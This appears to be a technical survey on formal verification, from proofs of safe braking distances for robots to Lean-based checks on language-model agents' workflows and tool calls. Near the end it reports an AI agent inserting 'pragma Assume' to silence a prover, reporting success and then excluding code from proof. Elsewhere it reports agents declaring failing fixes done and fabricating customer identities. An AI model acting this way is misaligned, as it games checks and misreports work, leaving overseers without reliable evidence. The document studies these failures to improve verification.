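| x′ = e & Q | Let x change at rate e for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |
| α; β | Run α, then β |
| α ∪ β | Run either α or β |
| α* | Repeat α any number of times, including none |

Consider a robot driving straight towards an obstacle. Let d be the distance between them, v the robot's speed and a its acceleration. The robot can brake at rate b or accelerate at rate A, and at most ε seconds pass between decisions. Its controller has three options, which are to brake, to stay at rest, or to accelerate if some condition called *safe* holds:

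a := −b ∪ (?v = 0; a := 0) ∪ (?safe; a := A)

The physics then runs until the next decision:

t := 0; (d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε)

The condition v ≥ 0 is there because braking doesn't make a robot reverse. The claim to prove is

v = 0 ∧ d > 0 → [(controller; physics)*] d > 0

The square brackets mean "after every run", as they did for the vacuum cleaner. The formula means that if the robot starts at rest and away from the obstacle, it is still away from the obstacle after every run of the controller and the physics. The physics can run for any length of time up to ε, so the claim also covers the time between decisions. Because ∪ leaves the choice open, a proof covers every controller that accelerates only when *safe* holds, however the choice is made.

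### What counts as safe

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved claims like this for robots that drive along curves. They first had to decide what a robot can reasonably promise, since somebody can always drive into a parked one. They use four notions of safety:

| Notion | What the robot guarantees | What it assumes about obstacles |
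|---|---|---|
| Static | It never touches an obstacle | They never move |
| Passive | It never touches an obstacle while it is moving | They never exceed a known speed V |
| Passive friendly | It also leaves obstacles enough room to stop | Their braking power and reaction time are also within known limits |
| Passive orientation | While moving, it avoids every obstacle it could see when it chose its path, and it can stop within the area it saw | Visible ones never exceed V, and unseen ones keep clear |

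A passively safe robot may stop right in front of a forklift truck that has no time to brake. Passive friendly safety rules this out with a formula that combines [ ] ("every run") and ⟨ ⟩ ("some run"). After every run of the robot, the obstacle must have at least one run in which it stops without a collision. The robot still counts as safe if the forklift driver could have stopped but chose not to brake.

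### Deriving the safe distance

Platzer's rule for loops produces the usual three obligations for an inductive invariant: it must hold at the start, survive each round of controller and physics, and imply the safety property. For fixed obstacles, Mitsch and colleagues use the invariant that the robot has room to brake. On a straight line, that is

d > v²/(2b)

The right-hand side is the distance the robot needs to stop from speed v. The robot starts at rest, so this distance is initially 0 and the invariant follows from d > 0. The paper's starting condition leaves out d > 0, but the theorem is false without it because the robot could start in contact with the obstacle. The third obligation follows immediately because a braking distance is never negative.

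The second obligation splits into one for each of the controller's options:

- **Brake:** d and v²/(2b) both fall at rate v, so the difference between them stays the same.
- **Stay at rest:** nothing changes.
- **Accelerate:** after t seconds, the robot has covered vt + At²/2 and its speed is v + At. For every t up to ε, the remaining distance must exceed the new braking distance:

d − (vt + At²/2) > (v + At)²/(2b)

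The argument for braking compares rates of change without solving the equations. It is an example of a differential invariant, and Mitsch and colleagues used differential invariants to handle curved paths.

The obligation for accelerating is hardest to meet at t = ε. Rearranging it for that case gives the missing condition *safe*:

d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

This is a weakest precondition, like the one for the purchasing agent's Confirm event. Suppose the robot travels at 2 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s², accelerates at 1 m/s² and decides every 0.1 s:

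| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before the next decision | 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1²/2 | 0.205 m |
| Speed at that point | 2 + 1 × 0.1 | 2.1 m/s |
| Braking distance from that speed | 2.1²/(2 × 2) | 1.1025 m |
| Total | 0.205 + 1.1025 | 1.3075 m |

The robot may therefore accelerate only if a fixed obstacle is more than about 1.31 m away.

### Leaving out the reaction delay

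Suppose the designer forgets the delay and lets the robot accelerate whenever d > v²/(2b). Four of the five obligations still hold, but the one for accelerating fails, with v = 2 and d = 1.1 as a counterexample. The robot may accelerate because 1.1 m is more than the 1 m it needs to stop. A tenth of a second later, it has 0.895 m left and needs 1.1025 m to stop. Even if it brakes fully from then on, it hits the obstacle at about 0.9 m/s.

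The robot can reach this state by accelerating from rest for two seconds towards an obstacle 3.1 m away. The problem is therefore an error in the design, not an invariant that is too weak. The robot's rule for accelerating treats its decisions as instantaneous.

Adding the 0.205 m that the robot covers during the delay does not fix the failed obligation, because the robot also gains speed in that time, which lengthens its braking distance by about 0.1 m. With d = 1.25, for instance, it would have 1.045 m left after the delay but need 1.1025 m to stop.

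The correct condition depends on how quickly the software makes decisions. If decisions can take 0.3 s, the robot needs 1.97 m instead of 1.31 m. The safety argument must therefore include evidence that the control software always finishes in time, even when the processor is busy. Without a limit on the delay, no distance would be enough, because the controller might never run again.

### Moving obstacles, sensor errors and weak brakes

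If obstacles can move at speed V, the robot must also allow for the distance they cover while it is stopping. In the example it may take 0.1 s to react and then 1.05 s to brake from 2.1 m/s. An obstacle approaching at 1 m/s covers 1.15 m in that time, so the robot needs 2.4575 m, or about 2.46 m. In general, Mitsch and colleagues require

d > v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

They prove further versions for less ideal conditions. Their formulas give these distances for the same robot at 2 m/s, where each row after the second makes one change to the second row:

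| What the robot has to allow for | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Fixed obstacles only | 1.31 m |
| Obstacles moving at up to 1 m/s | 2.46 m |
| The robot only holds its speed | 2.30 m |
| Its position is uncertain by 0.1 m | 2.56 m |
| Its speed reading is off by up to 0.1 m/s | 2.63 m |
| Obstacles need room to stop, react in 0.5 s and brake at 1 m/s² | 3.46 m |
| Its brakes may deliver only half their force | 4.61 m |

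In this example, a wet floor matters far more than an imprecise sensor.

The formulas are more reliable than the paper's table of example distances for moving obstacles, which repeats the figures for fixed ones. For a robot at 1 m/s that brakes and accelerates at 1 m/s² and decides every 0.05 s, with obstacles also moving at 1 m/s, the table gives 0.61 m, but the formula gives 1.70 m. The proofs measure distance as the larger of the separations along two axes to keep the arithmetic simple, so an obstacle on the diagonal may have to be up to 1.41 times as far away as one along an axis.

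Such caution can stop a robot from doing its job. If obstacles can move at 2 m/s, a robot that brakes and accelerates at 2 m/s² and makes a decision every 0.1 s needs 0.42 m of clearance to set off from rest. It therefore could not start through a doorway that leaves it only 0.25 m.

Mitsch and colleagues therefore also prove that a robot can reach a waypoint on a straight, empty path. At least one run enters the goal region, and no run overshoots it. The robot can thus get there if it chooses well, but the model also allows it never to move. The region has to be longer than the distance the robot covers in one reaction time plus its braking distance. At 0.5 m/s, with the example's brakes and reaction time, that is about 11 cm. A further theorem adds a deadline and covers every run. With moving obstacles, such results need assumptions about cooperation, because somebody could stand in the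 way forever.

### What the provers take on trust

Mitsch and colleagues used KeYmaera, a prover for this logic, and it carried out 85% of the proof steps automatically. People supplied the invariants and simplified some of the arithmetic. Its successor, KeYmaera X, has a core of under 2,000 lines, according to Platzer, but users normally also have to trust Mathematica or Z3 for statements about real numbers.

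The core also takes the logic's axioms as given. *Embedding Differential Dynamic Logic in PVS* (Slagel, Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) instead defines hybrid programs inside the proof assistant PVS and proves each rule as a lemma. Users can then use NASA's library of more than 38,000 proved lemmas, including facts about trigonometric functions, and reason about an unknown number of vehicles.

### Checking the model while the robot runs

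All these proofs are about a model. Platzer points out that renaming a proved model of a bouncing ball "car" would not make any car safer. Mitsch and colleagues carry their results over to a real robot with ModelPlex, a method that derives run-time checks from the model and proves that the checks are correct. There are two kinds:

- A controller monitor examines each decision before the robot acts on it. If the navigation software wants to accelerate when *safe* is false, the monitor overrules it and the robot brakes.
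- A model monitor compares successive sensor readings and tests whether the model allows the change between them. If a person was 3 m from a stationary robot and is 2.8 m away a tenth of a second later, that person is moving at 2 m/s, and the assumption V = 1 is false.

The controller monitor removes the need to verify the navigation software itself, which may be large and change often. The model monitor can expose assumptions that looked harmless. Platzer's example is a proof that a dropped ball never rises above its starting height, using a model in which the ball loses no speed when it bounces. A real ball loses speed, so the monitor would report a mismatch even though the ball stays below that height.

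A warning may come too late to prevent harm. Suppose the example robot is accelerating from 2 m/s with a person 2.5 m away, which the rule for V = 1 allows, and the person runs towards it at 3 m/s. A tenth of a second later, the monitor detects the violation and the robot brakes. The robot and the person still collide, with the robot moving at about 1.2 m/s. V should therefore be a speed that people in that building don't exceed.

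ModelPlex produces conditions on exact real numbers, which a robot's processor can't compute with. Platzer describes another tool, VeriPhy, which turns the conditions into machine code and uses a chain of theorem provers to show that the code preserves the safety result.

### Learned controllers and real software

The same method works when a neural network drives. The network must accelerate only when *safe* is true, but it doesn't have to be part of the hybrid program. Engineers can ensure the condition holds by checking each output while the vehicle is running, or by proving it in advance for every combination of distance and speed the network could receive. That proof only has to cover single decisions, because the proof about the loop covers what happens over time.

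*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies both ways to a car with a neural controller on a straight highway. The proof of the safe controller holds for every choice of the model's parameters and for unlimited time. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on drug delivery, describes a related method called VerSAILLE, which derives the network's specification from a controller proved safe in KeYmaera X. Researchers have demonstrated VerSAILLE on aircraft collision avoidance. Checking the network alone, without this proof's link to the physics, could not show that the aircraft stays safe over time.

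Proof can also be used earlier, during training. In *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) trained networks to plan paths that satisfy temporal formulas. They used Isabelle to verify the loss function, which measures how far a path is from satisfying the formula. Their proof shows that training penalises paths that violate the formula, but not that the trained network always obeys it, so such a network would still need a monitor or a proof of its own.

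Conventional control software differs from its model in another way, because hybrid programs use ideal arithmetic. *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (2025) considers a car that approaches a stop sign under the control of a Java program. KeYmaera X cannot reason directly about Java, where an integer that grows too large can wrap around and become negative. The paper's framework combines a Java prover's verification of the controller with KeYmaera X's analysis of the motion in a single proof. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) starts from existing driving software. It models a vehicle that follows waypoints, states safety and liveness properties for it in KeYmaera X, and uses run-time monitoring to connect the model to the actual controller.

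### Assurance evidence from RoboChart models

A robot's software can also fail in ways that have nothing to do with braking distances, for example by waiting forever for a message. RoboChart is a language for modelling such software as state machines, and it represents the physical robot only by the events, variables and operations it offers. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, turn checks of RoboChart models into evidence for an assurance case in four steps:

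1. An engineer rewrites each requirement using a template, such as "When *event* occurs, *event* shall also be seen".
2. Software turns the result into a formal assertion.
3. A suitable tool checks it. The model checker FDR handles the order and timing of events, PRISM handles probabilities, and Isabelle handles some proofs that the software never gets stuck.
4. Software attaches the result to the matching claim in the assurance case and replaces any older result.

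They applied this to a mail robot, a painting robot, a robot that unscrews laptop screens, and an underwater vehicle. They used Isabelle for the underwater vehicle, which has a safety monitor, the Last Response Engine, to keep it from hitting structures on the seabed. The monitor's model has only five states and 18 transitions, but FDR could not check it directly because it has real-number parameters. They used Isabelle to prove that the monitor is free of deadlock, meaning that it never reaches a state in which no further step is possible. A specialised proof method reduced the claim to a simpler condition, and Sledgehammer found a one-line proof of that condition.

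This is useful evidence, since a safety monitor that freezes gives no protection. But it does not show that the monitor reacts correctly or soon enough to prevent a collision. Showing that would require a model of the vehicle's motion, like the one for ground robots.

Freedom from deadlock also affects what the FDR results show. A gas-detecting robot, for example, must drop a flag when it finds a dangerous gas. FDR checks that the specification allows every sequence of events the software can produce. Software that deadlocked after detecting gas would produce no forbidden sequence, so it would pass. The flag requirement therefore needs at least a separate proof that the software cannot deadlock.

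The mail robot's requirements are weak for another reason. The robot should deliver its mail without running out of power, but one requirement says only that the probability of running out at each office must be below 0.5. PRISM confirmed this for all eight offices. However, a robot that was certain to run out, and equally likely to do so at each office, would also pass, because the probability at each would be 0.125. A limit on the total probability would express the aim better.

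The automatic steps other than verification took less than a second per case study. Yan and colleagues estimate that rewriting a requirement takes 5 to 10 minutes, whereas writing an assertion and updating the assurance case by hand takes 4 to 12 minutes. The first pass therefore saves little time, although the engineer needs less knowledge of the formal languages. The larger benefit comes when the model changes, because the software can repeat every check and replace the old evidence. If a check fails, the software records the failure in the assurance case, but an engineer has to go back to FDR, PRISM or Isabelle to find out why.

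## Language-model agents

A neural controller in a car only has to satisfy an inequality, but no inequality captures whether a language model does its job. Current methods therefore leave the language model unverified and prove statements about the agent's workflow or its actions. The obligation can go in three places:

| Place | What somebody proves | When | What the proof assumes about the language model |
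|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Earlier steps establish what each later step needs | Before the agent runs | It carries out every step correctly |
| Policy | The software that checks tool calls applies the formal policy exactly | Once, when engineers build the policy | Nothing |
| Individual call | This call, with these arguments, keeps the agreed constraints | Before each call | Nothing |

A proof that assumes nothing about the language model holds even if the model's outputs are wrong or malicious, but it cannot show that the agent will finish its task.

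### Proving that a workflow fits together

*Lean4Agent* represents a workflow as a graph of steps, each with instructions for the language model, a precondition and a postcondition. Lean first checks the structure, for example that no step reads an unset variable. It then checks that each step's precondition follows from the initial inputs and the postconditions of earlier steps.

The second check relies on an assumption called LLMExec. For every step i and every context Π, which is the set of facts established so far,

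Π ⊨ preᵢ ⇒ ∃Π′. (Π′ = LLM(i, Π) ∧ Π′ ⊨ postᵢ)

Here ⊨ means "satisfies", and LLM(i, Π) is the context after the language model has carried out step i. According to the paper, the formula means that if the precondition holds, the step *can* make the postcondition true. This is weaker than a Hoare triple, which requires the postcondition to hold for every possible result. A language model may give a different result each time, and small error rates compound over many steps. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes ten steps correctly only about 60% of the time.

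A workflow that passes is therefore consistent, but the agent can still fail. In one coding task, GPT-5.2 followed a verified workflow to the step that checks the repair, then treated the fault as fixed although some tests still failed. The proof about the workflow was still correct, but LLMExec was false for that run. *Lean4Agent* looks for such cases by testing recorded runs against the postconditions. It does this with Lean, ordinary programs or, for conditions stated only in words, another language model.

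### Did verification cause the improvement?

To test whether the check is useful, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write candidate workflows and their conditions. For each of two kinds of task, they randomly chose three workflows that passed the check and three that failed. Five language models then used these workflows on 50 hard coding problems and 100 multiple-choice questions about AI papers.

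| Tasks | Success with passing workflows | Success with failing workflows | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 58.3% | 43.5% | 14.8 (10.0 to 19.6) |
| Paper reading | 36.6% | 27.5% | 9.1 (5.7 to 13.1) |

The average advantage is 11.94 percentage points. For one model, GLM-5, the paper reports a difference of 10.83 points on the reading questions, but its own figures give 12.33. The averages use the correct number.

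This comparison doesn't show that verification caused the gain. The passing workflows also had more precise variables and better retry loops, so careful drafting could explain both the pass and the higher score. Each group had only three workflows, so one unusually bad workflow could shift the result, and testing more models or problems would not fix that.

The check also tests whether workflows follow advice about good design. Of 40 workflows for the reading questions, 21 failed. Only eight failed when the researchers removed the rules about the workflow as a whole, such as a rule against letting the verdict on one answer influence the next. Many failures therefore came from breaking design rules that someone had chosen to put in the library.

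Repairs provide better evidence. In one failing coding workflow, Lean showed that later steps needed information from a conversation they had no access to. After the researchers gave those steps access and reran the workflow, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 52% to 62%, and GLM-5's from 48% to 60%. A failing reading workflow did not pass the reasons for each verdict to the final step. Once it did, GLM-5's success rate rose from 22% to 43%. In both cases the check identified a specific defect, and removing it probably caused the gain.

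A person might have found the same defects without Lean, but GPT-5.5 apparently did not. When it rated the six coding workflows, it gave the failing ones higher scores on average (5.7 against 3.3). The advantage also appeared, at 11.7 points, in a second set of reading workflows written by GPT-5.4. Formal checking therefore seems to help, but two repaired workflows are too few to show by how much. It is also unclear whether the gain shrinks as models improve, because the two smaller models gained more than the others on coding but less on reading.

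The researchers checked all 1,460 conditions by hand and found 36 errors, nearly all of which made a condition too permissive. Correcting the errors did not change any workflow's verdict.

### Proving once that a policy check is correct

Sankar and colleagues put the obligation on the software that decides whether a tool call may run. Their system, LEANGUARD, has three kinds of rule. A permit makes a class of calls possible, a requirement adds a condition, and a prohibition rules a call out. For a call in context c, which includes its arguments, the current records and the history, the decision is

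allow(c) ⇔ (some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition holds) ∧ (no rule gave an error)

where only rules that apply to the call count. The last condition prevents missing data from counting as permission. If an order's status is missing, for example, the rule "the order has not been cancelled" should give an error, not "true".

The main proof shows that two definitions of the policy language agree for every formula and every history. One is the program that evaluates the rules, and the other is a mathematical definition in LeanLTL, a Lean library for temporal logic. The policies refer to past events, but ordinary temporal logic describes future ones, so Sankar and colleagues list the history from newest to oldest, which turns ONCE into "eventually". Lean checks the proof when the policy is built, so no call needs a new one.

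LEANGUARD addresses two problems from earlier sections. It records a call before the tool runs, so an agent cannot repeat a single-use action while its outcome is unknown. It also limits a customer's confirmation to a single use, for one action with its exact arguments, whereas in the tests of O1 to O5 one approval excused every later risky action.

Sankar and colleagues tested LEANGUARD on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with five Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters. The policies had 45 rules for 43 tools in a shop, an airline and a phone company. The agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records when they ran without LEANGUARD, and none when they ran with it.

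The zero follows from the design, because the same rules determine which calls may run and which count as violations. The 33 calls are more informative. They occurred in 28 of 1,390 runs, or about 2%. This is a lower bound, because a recording cannot show whether the customer would have given the required confirmation.

A language model judged the runs against the full written policy. It flagged 9.7% of them without LEANGUARD, and 6.5% when LEANGUARD was on and explained its refusals. Some of the remaining cases involved requirements that nobody had formalised, and others were the judge's mistakes.

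### What the policy check cost

Refusing calls can prevent an agent from finishing its task. These are the shares of τ²-bench tasks that the agents completed:

| Tasks | No check | Refusal without a reason | Refusal with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Phone company | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| All | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

With reasons, the overall loss could be due to chance (p = 0.21), but in the shop the loss is about eight points. A repeat with one of the models and four runs per task also showed a fall in the shop, from 86.9% to 75.0%. One possible cause is a shop rule, applied to 158 of the refused calls, that is stricter than the written policy.

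After a refusal, agents seldom met the missing requirement and then carried out the action. They did so for 34 of 620 refused actions (5.5%) when they received no reason for the refusal, and for 48 of 526 (9.1%) when they received one. Even a perfect agent would not have carried out all the others, because the policy should stop many of them.

Lean could sometimes find a correction itself. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent tries to spend 70, Lean can propose spending 40 and prove that the policy allows it, provided the task permits a smaller amount. Sankar and colleagues ran this search on recorded refusals. It found a provably allowed correction for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument, typically in about two milliseconds. Most of these corrections sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received the corrections, so the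 test doesn't show how many more tasks the agents would have completed with them.

The drop in completed tasks was much larger on DTap, a benchmark that mixes ordinary tasks with attempts to make an agent misbehave. The agents were allowed to read the customer's records and public data, but not to change anything. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The attack success rate fell from 57.9% to 5.9% for one class of attack and from 22.3% to 3.8% for another.

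This fall was mainly due to the choice of permissions rather than the use of proof. The agents completed no ordinary tasks in travel, finance or law, where tasks usually require changing something. In the phone company's tasks, which rarely require changes, the completion rate for ordinary tasks stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of the first class of attack fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. About half of the ordinary tasks that agents completed only without LEANGUARD were medical tasks in which the policy blocked the patient's registration.

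The low attack rates come partly from the same restriction, because an agent that cannot change data can do little damage. A fair test of the policy would let agents make the changes that ordinary tasks require. LEANGUARD allowed no calls that changed data in any of the 289 attacks that still succeeded. The harm was in the agent's written reply, which LEANGUARD does not check.

### Proving that each call keeps a contract

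*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires the agent to prove that each call is safe before the call runs, whereas a fixed policy must specify the safe calls in advance. The two parties to a task sign a formal contract, and software called the Airlock holds the money and documents involved. For every call, the Airlock derives the proof obligation and checks the agent's proof.

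The contract has a constraint C, which must hold in every state while it is active. Each tool has a model D(i, s, s′), which is true if a call with input i that starts in state s could pass through state s′. The agent may see only part of the state, written View(s). If it sees v, its obligation is

∀s. (active(s) ∧ View(s) = v ∧ C(s)) ⇒ (∃s′. D(i, s, s′)) ∧ (∀s′. D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′))

The part before the first ⇒ covers every state that the agent cannot rule out. The condition with ∃ is like Event-B's feasibility rule and prevents a tool model with no outcomes from making the proof vacuous. The final condition is invariant preservation, extended to the states during the call. This proof covers a single call with its actual arguments, whereas an Event-B proof covers an event for all its parameters before the system runs.

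The state may change while the agent searches for a proof. The full version therefore requires the call to be safe even after up to n rounds of the Airlock's maintenance, and the Airlock rejects the call if more rounds have passed.

### One rejected booking and one accepted booking

In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract has three constraints:

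- Total commitments, including fees, are at most 2,000 euros.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The agency earns a commission from the Hotel Belvedere, so its agent first tries to book one night there for up to 260 euros. After obtaining a rating of 8, it then tries to book the Hotel Aurora for up to 900 euros. The agent has spent nothing when it makes either request.

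| What must hold after the call | Belvedere | Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| Spending is at most 2,000 | 0 + 260 ≤ 2,000 | 0 + 900 ≤ 2,000 |
| The passport goes only to the consulate | The call does not send it | The call does not send it |
| The rating is at least 7 | No rating exists: **fails** | 8 ≥ 7 |

The Belvedere obligation is false, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock does not make the booking. The agent then asks for a rating and receives a 5. When it asks again, the Airlock returns the recorded answer. All three conditions hold for the Aurora, so the booking goes ahead. The constraints must also hold during the call, and they do, because the 900-euro cap includes fees. The Airlock needs no information about the commission.

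The agent can now spend up to 1,100 euros on the other two nights. A simpler policy that limits each night to 600 euros would also keep the total below 2,000, but it would reject a first night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, which total only 1,900. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, given the tool models and what the agent can see, any rule that allows a call their obligation rules out is unsafe.

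Their main theorem is that the constraints hold from the moment the contract starts until it closes, whatever the agent does. It relies on four assumptions:

- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The tool models include everything that can happen during a call.
- The Airlock starts the contract in an acceptable state and keeps it acceptable between calls.
- The Airlock's software runs as specified.

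None of these is about the agent, but a language model can still affect the result. In this contract, the hotel ratings come from a model with a fixed prompt, and both parties agree to treat its answers as correct. If it gives a poor hotel an 8, the proof will still succeed. The contract's records can also be wrong, for example if a hotel cancels a confirmed room, so Ciliberto and colleagues require separate evidence that the records match reality.

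The contract may also omit an important requirement. The agency receives 300 euros once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the visa has been granted. As printed, neither this goal nor the constraints specify a destination, so booking three nights in the wrong city would satisfy the booking requirement.

Ciliberto and colleagues checked their theory in Lean but left practical evaluation to future work, so they report no figures for how often agents find the required proofs in time or how many tasks the agents complete. Current provers should easily handle simple arithmetic like that in the Aurora booking. Obligations that involve hidden information and many possible outcomes could be much harder to prove, and a call without a proof cannot run even if it is safe.

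### Blocking unsafe actions and finishing tasks

The survey by Dantas and colleagues reports that, in most settings, agents finished under 5% of their tasks safely and correctly, even when enforcement checks stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions. The survey calls this the verifier tax, but the result comes from only one study.

That study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, 2026), tested two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on simulated airline and shop tasks. The 94% is the best rate in any setting, so it may not come from the same settings as the figure below 5%. The models completed many tasks successfully but unsafely, mainly by making up customer identities when a task required authentication. After a blocked action, GPT-OSS-20B recovered 21% of the time on simpler tasks, but recovery was close to zero on complex shop tasks.

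Dantas and colleagues rate this finding at their lowest level of certainty and call for replication. The low completion rate may be due as much to weak models as to enforcement. In the LEANGUARD tests, which used a later version of the same benchmark, agents completed 70.9% of tasks without making any call the formal policy forbade. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models, tasks and policies were different, but the second shows that strict enforcement can leave most tasks achievable.

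Enforcement can increase task success. Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, guides the language model towards a permitted call while the model is writing it, instead of only refusing a forbidden one. According to the survey, this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a gain in task success from simple Python checks on a call's arguments and the database. On its benchmark, a forbidden action could silently corrupt the records and make the task impossible to complete, and blocking the action prevented this.

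To measure how much a check reduces an agent's usefulness, researchers have to run the agent with the check in place. Ray (2026) shows in *What Can Be Enforced?* that once blocking changes what an agent does next, recordings made without a check may not reveal the trade-off between safety and usefulness. Researchers can replay a recording to count the calls a policy would have refused, but they can't tell from it whether the agent would have found a permitted way to finish or another unsafe one.

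### Which policies a gate can enforce

Ray also asks which policies a gate can enforce. A gate checks each action before it happens and either allows or blocks it. To enforce a policy exactly, it must prevent every violation and never interfere with a run that would have complied.

Ray proves that a gate can do this only for safety properties, and only if it can tell whether the history so far is still acceptable. If both conditions hold, the gate blocks the first action that would make the history unacceptable. If the policy is not a safety property, some run violates it without ever reaching a point where compliance becomes impossible. The gate has to allow each action in that run because the run could still turn out to comply, so it allows the whole run.

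The gate can enforce a daily limit on payments to each recipient by keeping only a running total for each recipient and day. It cannot enforce a rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. If it allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, and the payment cannot be undone. If it blocks the payment, it may interfere with an agent that would have confirmed it. A designer could instead forbid each new payment until the previous one has been confirmed. The gate can enforce this rule, although the last payment might never be confirmed.

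The theorem also assumes that the gate has correct information about every condition it checks. That is reasonable for an account balance, but only a fallible judge can decide whether an email contains personal information. The gate will then miss some violations or wrongly block some emails. Ray shows that any given information allows a best possible trade-off between these two errors, and that combining judges cannot improve on it unless they add information.

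### Why no finite rulebook certifies every safe program

The second theoretical result is about approving a whole program before it runs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that reads a program and looks for a certificate that the program will never perform some forbidden operation. A finite rulebook whose certificates a computer can check in finite time cannot certify every safe program without also certifying an unsafe one.

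The proof uses the halting problem. For any computation M, one can write a program that runs M internally and then performs the forbidden operation. This program is safe exactly when M never stops. If a perfect rulebook existed, one could find out whether M stops by running M while searching for a certificate that the program is safe. Either M would eventually stop or the search would eventually find a certificate. This method would decide for every computation whether it stops, which Turing proved impossible.

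One of the paper's example programs searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A certificate that this program is safe would prove Goldbach's conjecture.

If a program violates a prohibition, anyone can confirm this by running it until it does the forbidden thing, but watching it behave well never proves that it always will. For the requirement that a program eventually answers every request, neither compliance nor violation can always be confirmed, because no finite number of answers covers all future requests and a missing answer might still arrive. A time limit makes every case decidable in principle, but for some programs any checker that is always right must run for roughly the whole limit.

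A gate can still enforce the same prohibition, without determining whether M will stop, by blocking the forbidden operation when the program attempts it. The disadvantage is that the program may already have done part of its work by then.

The theorem does not rule out proofs for particular programs either. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty comes from programs built to cause it, not from typical ones. A gatekeeper can also settle for a rulebook that includes every program it must allow and none it must refuse, and leave the rest undecided. If it accepts only programs that come with a valid proof, it will reject some safe ones, but whoever wrote the program has to find the proof.

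## Checking that a discharged obligation means what it seems to

A gatekeeper that accepts only proved programs can still let a harmful one through, because the proof may leave out what matters. Tools could discharge every obligation for the purchasing agent while it had any of these faults:

| Cause | Example | Why the tools report success |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing requirement | The agent buys things that nobody approved | No obligation mentions approval |
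| Vacuous specification | The guard of Confirm requires both f ≥ 1 and f ≤ 0 | Anything follows from a contradiction |
| Unproved assumption | The code assumes s + r + f ≤ 100 just before it confirms an order | The prover treats the assumption as a fact |
| Code excluded from proof | A refund function outside the proof changes s | The prover never examines that function |
| False assumption about the surroundings | The shop starts charging a fee of 8 | The obligations for Confirm assume a fee of at most 5 |
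| Gap between model and program | The program uses 8-bit numbers, in which 100 + 30 + 5 becomes −121 | The proof uses whole numbers of any size |

A simple search of the source code can find some of these, such as the unproved assumption. To find the others, somebody has to compare the proof with something outside it, such as a written standard, another program or the shop's price list.

### Security software written by AI agents

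Several of these faults appeared in a project at the German security company secunet. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how AI agents wrote security software in SPARK and proved it with GNATprove. The agents ran first on GPT-5.5 and later on Claude Opus 4.8. They produced encryption routines, network protocols and a chat client, along with contracts, proofs and tests. A human supervisor chose between the agents' proposals and reviewed their work, but wrote no code or proofs.

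GNATprove discharged 49,280 obligations for about 78,000 lines of code. Of these, 5,039 belong to a hash map that a person wrote. The proofs establish much more about some parts than others:

| Software | What the proofs establish | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Hash functions, AES encryption, X25519 key exchange | The code computes what a mathematical model specifies | Published test answers |
| Encryption and signatures meant to withstand quantum computers | No run-time errors, such as reading outside an array | Published test answers |
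| The network protocols SSH, IKEv2 and TLS | No run-time errors | Connections to software that other people wrote |

A program can be free of run-time errors and still compute the wrong thing. This happened with SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. The two sides agree on a secret K and a value H, then derive each encryption key by hashing four items in a fixed order. The standard requires

HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)

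where ‖ joins the items together and X is a letter that identifies the key. The agent swapped two of them and wrote HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id). All 1,190 obligations for the SSH code held, because nobody had specified the order. The opening handshake worked too, since it depends on H but not on the derived keys. The fault appeared only when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. Two copies of the agent's program would have derived the same wrong keys and understood each other perfectly.

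A second defect was in FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme that comes in several sizes. The agent encoded two bits in each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest size. Every obligation still held, and the smallest size passed its published tests. Only the tests for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

### An agent that silenced the prover

While working on another scheme, ML-KEM, the agent could not discharge some obligations. It inserted `pragma Assume` statements, which tell GNATprove to accept a claim without proof, and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and the agents' instructions now forbid these statements. The agent later bypassed the prover again by marking many pieces of code `SPARK_Mode => Off`, which excludes them from proof. Philipp could not ban that setting because some code, such as code that handles network connections, needs it, so people have to review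 each use.

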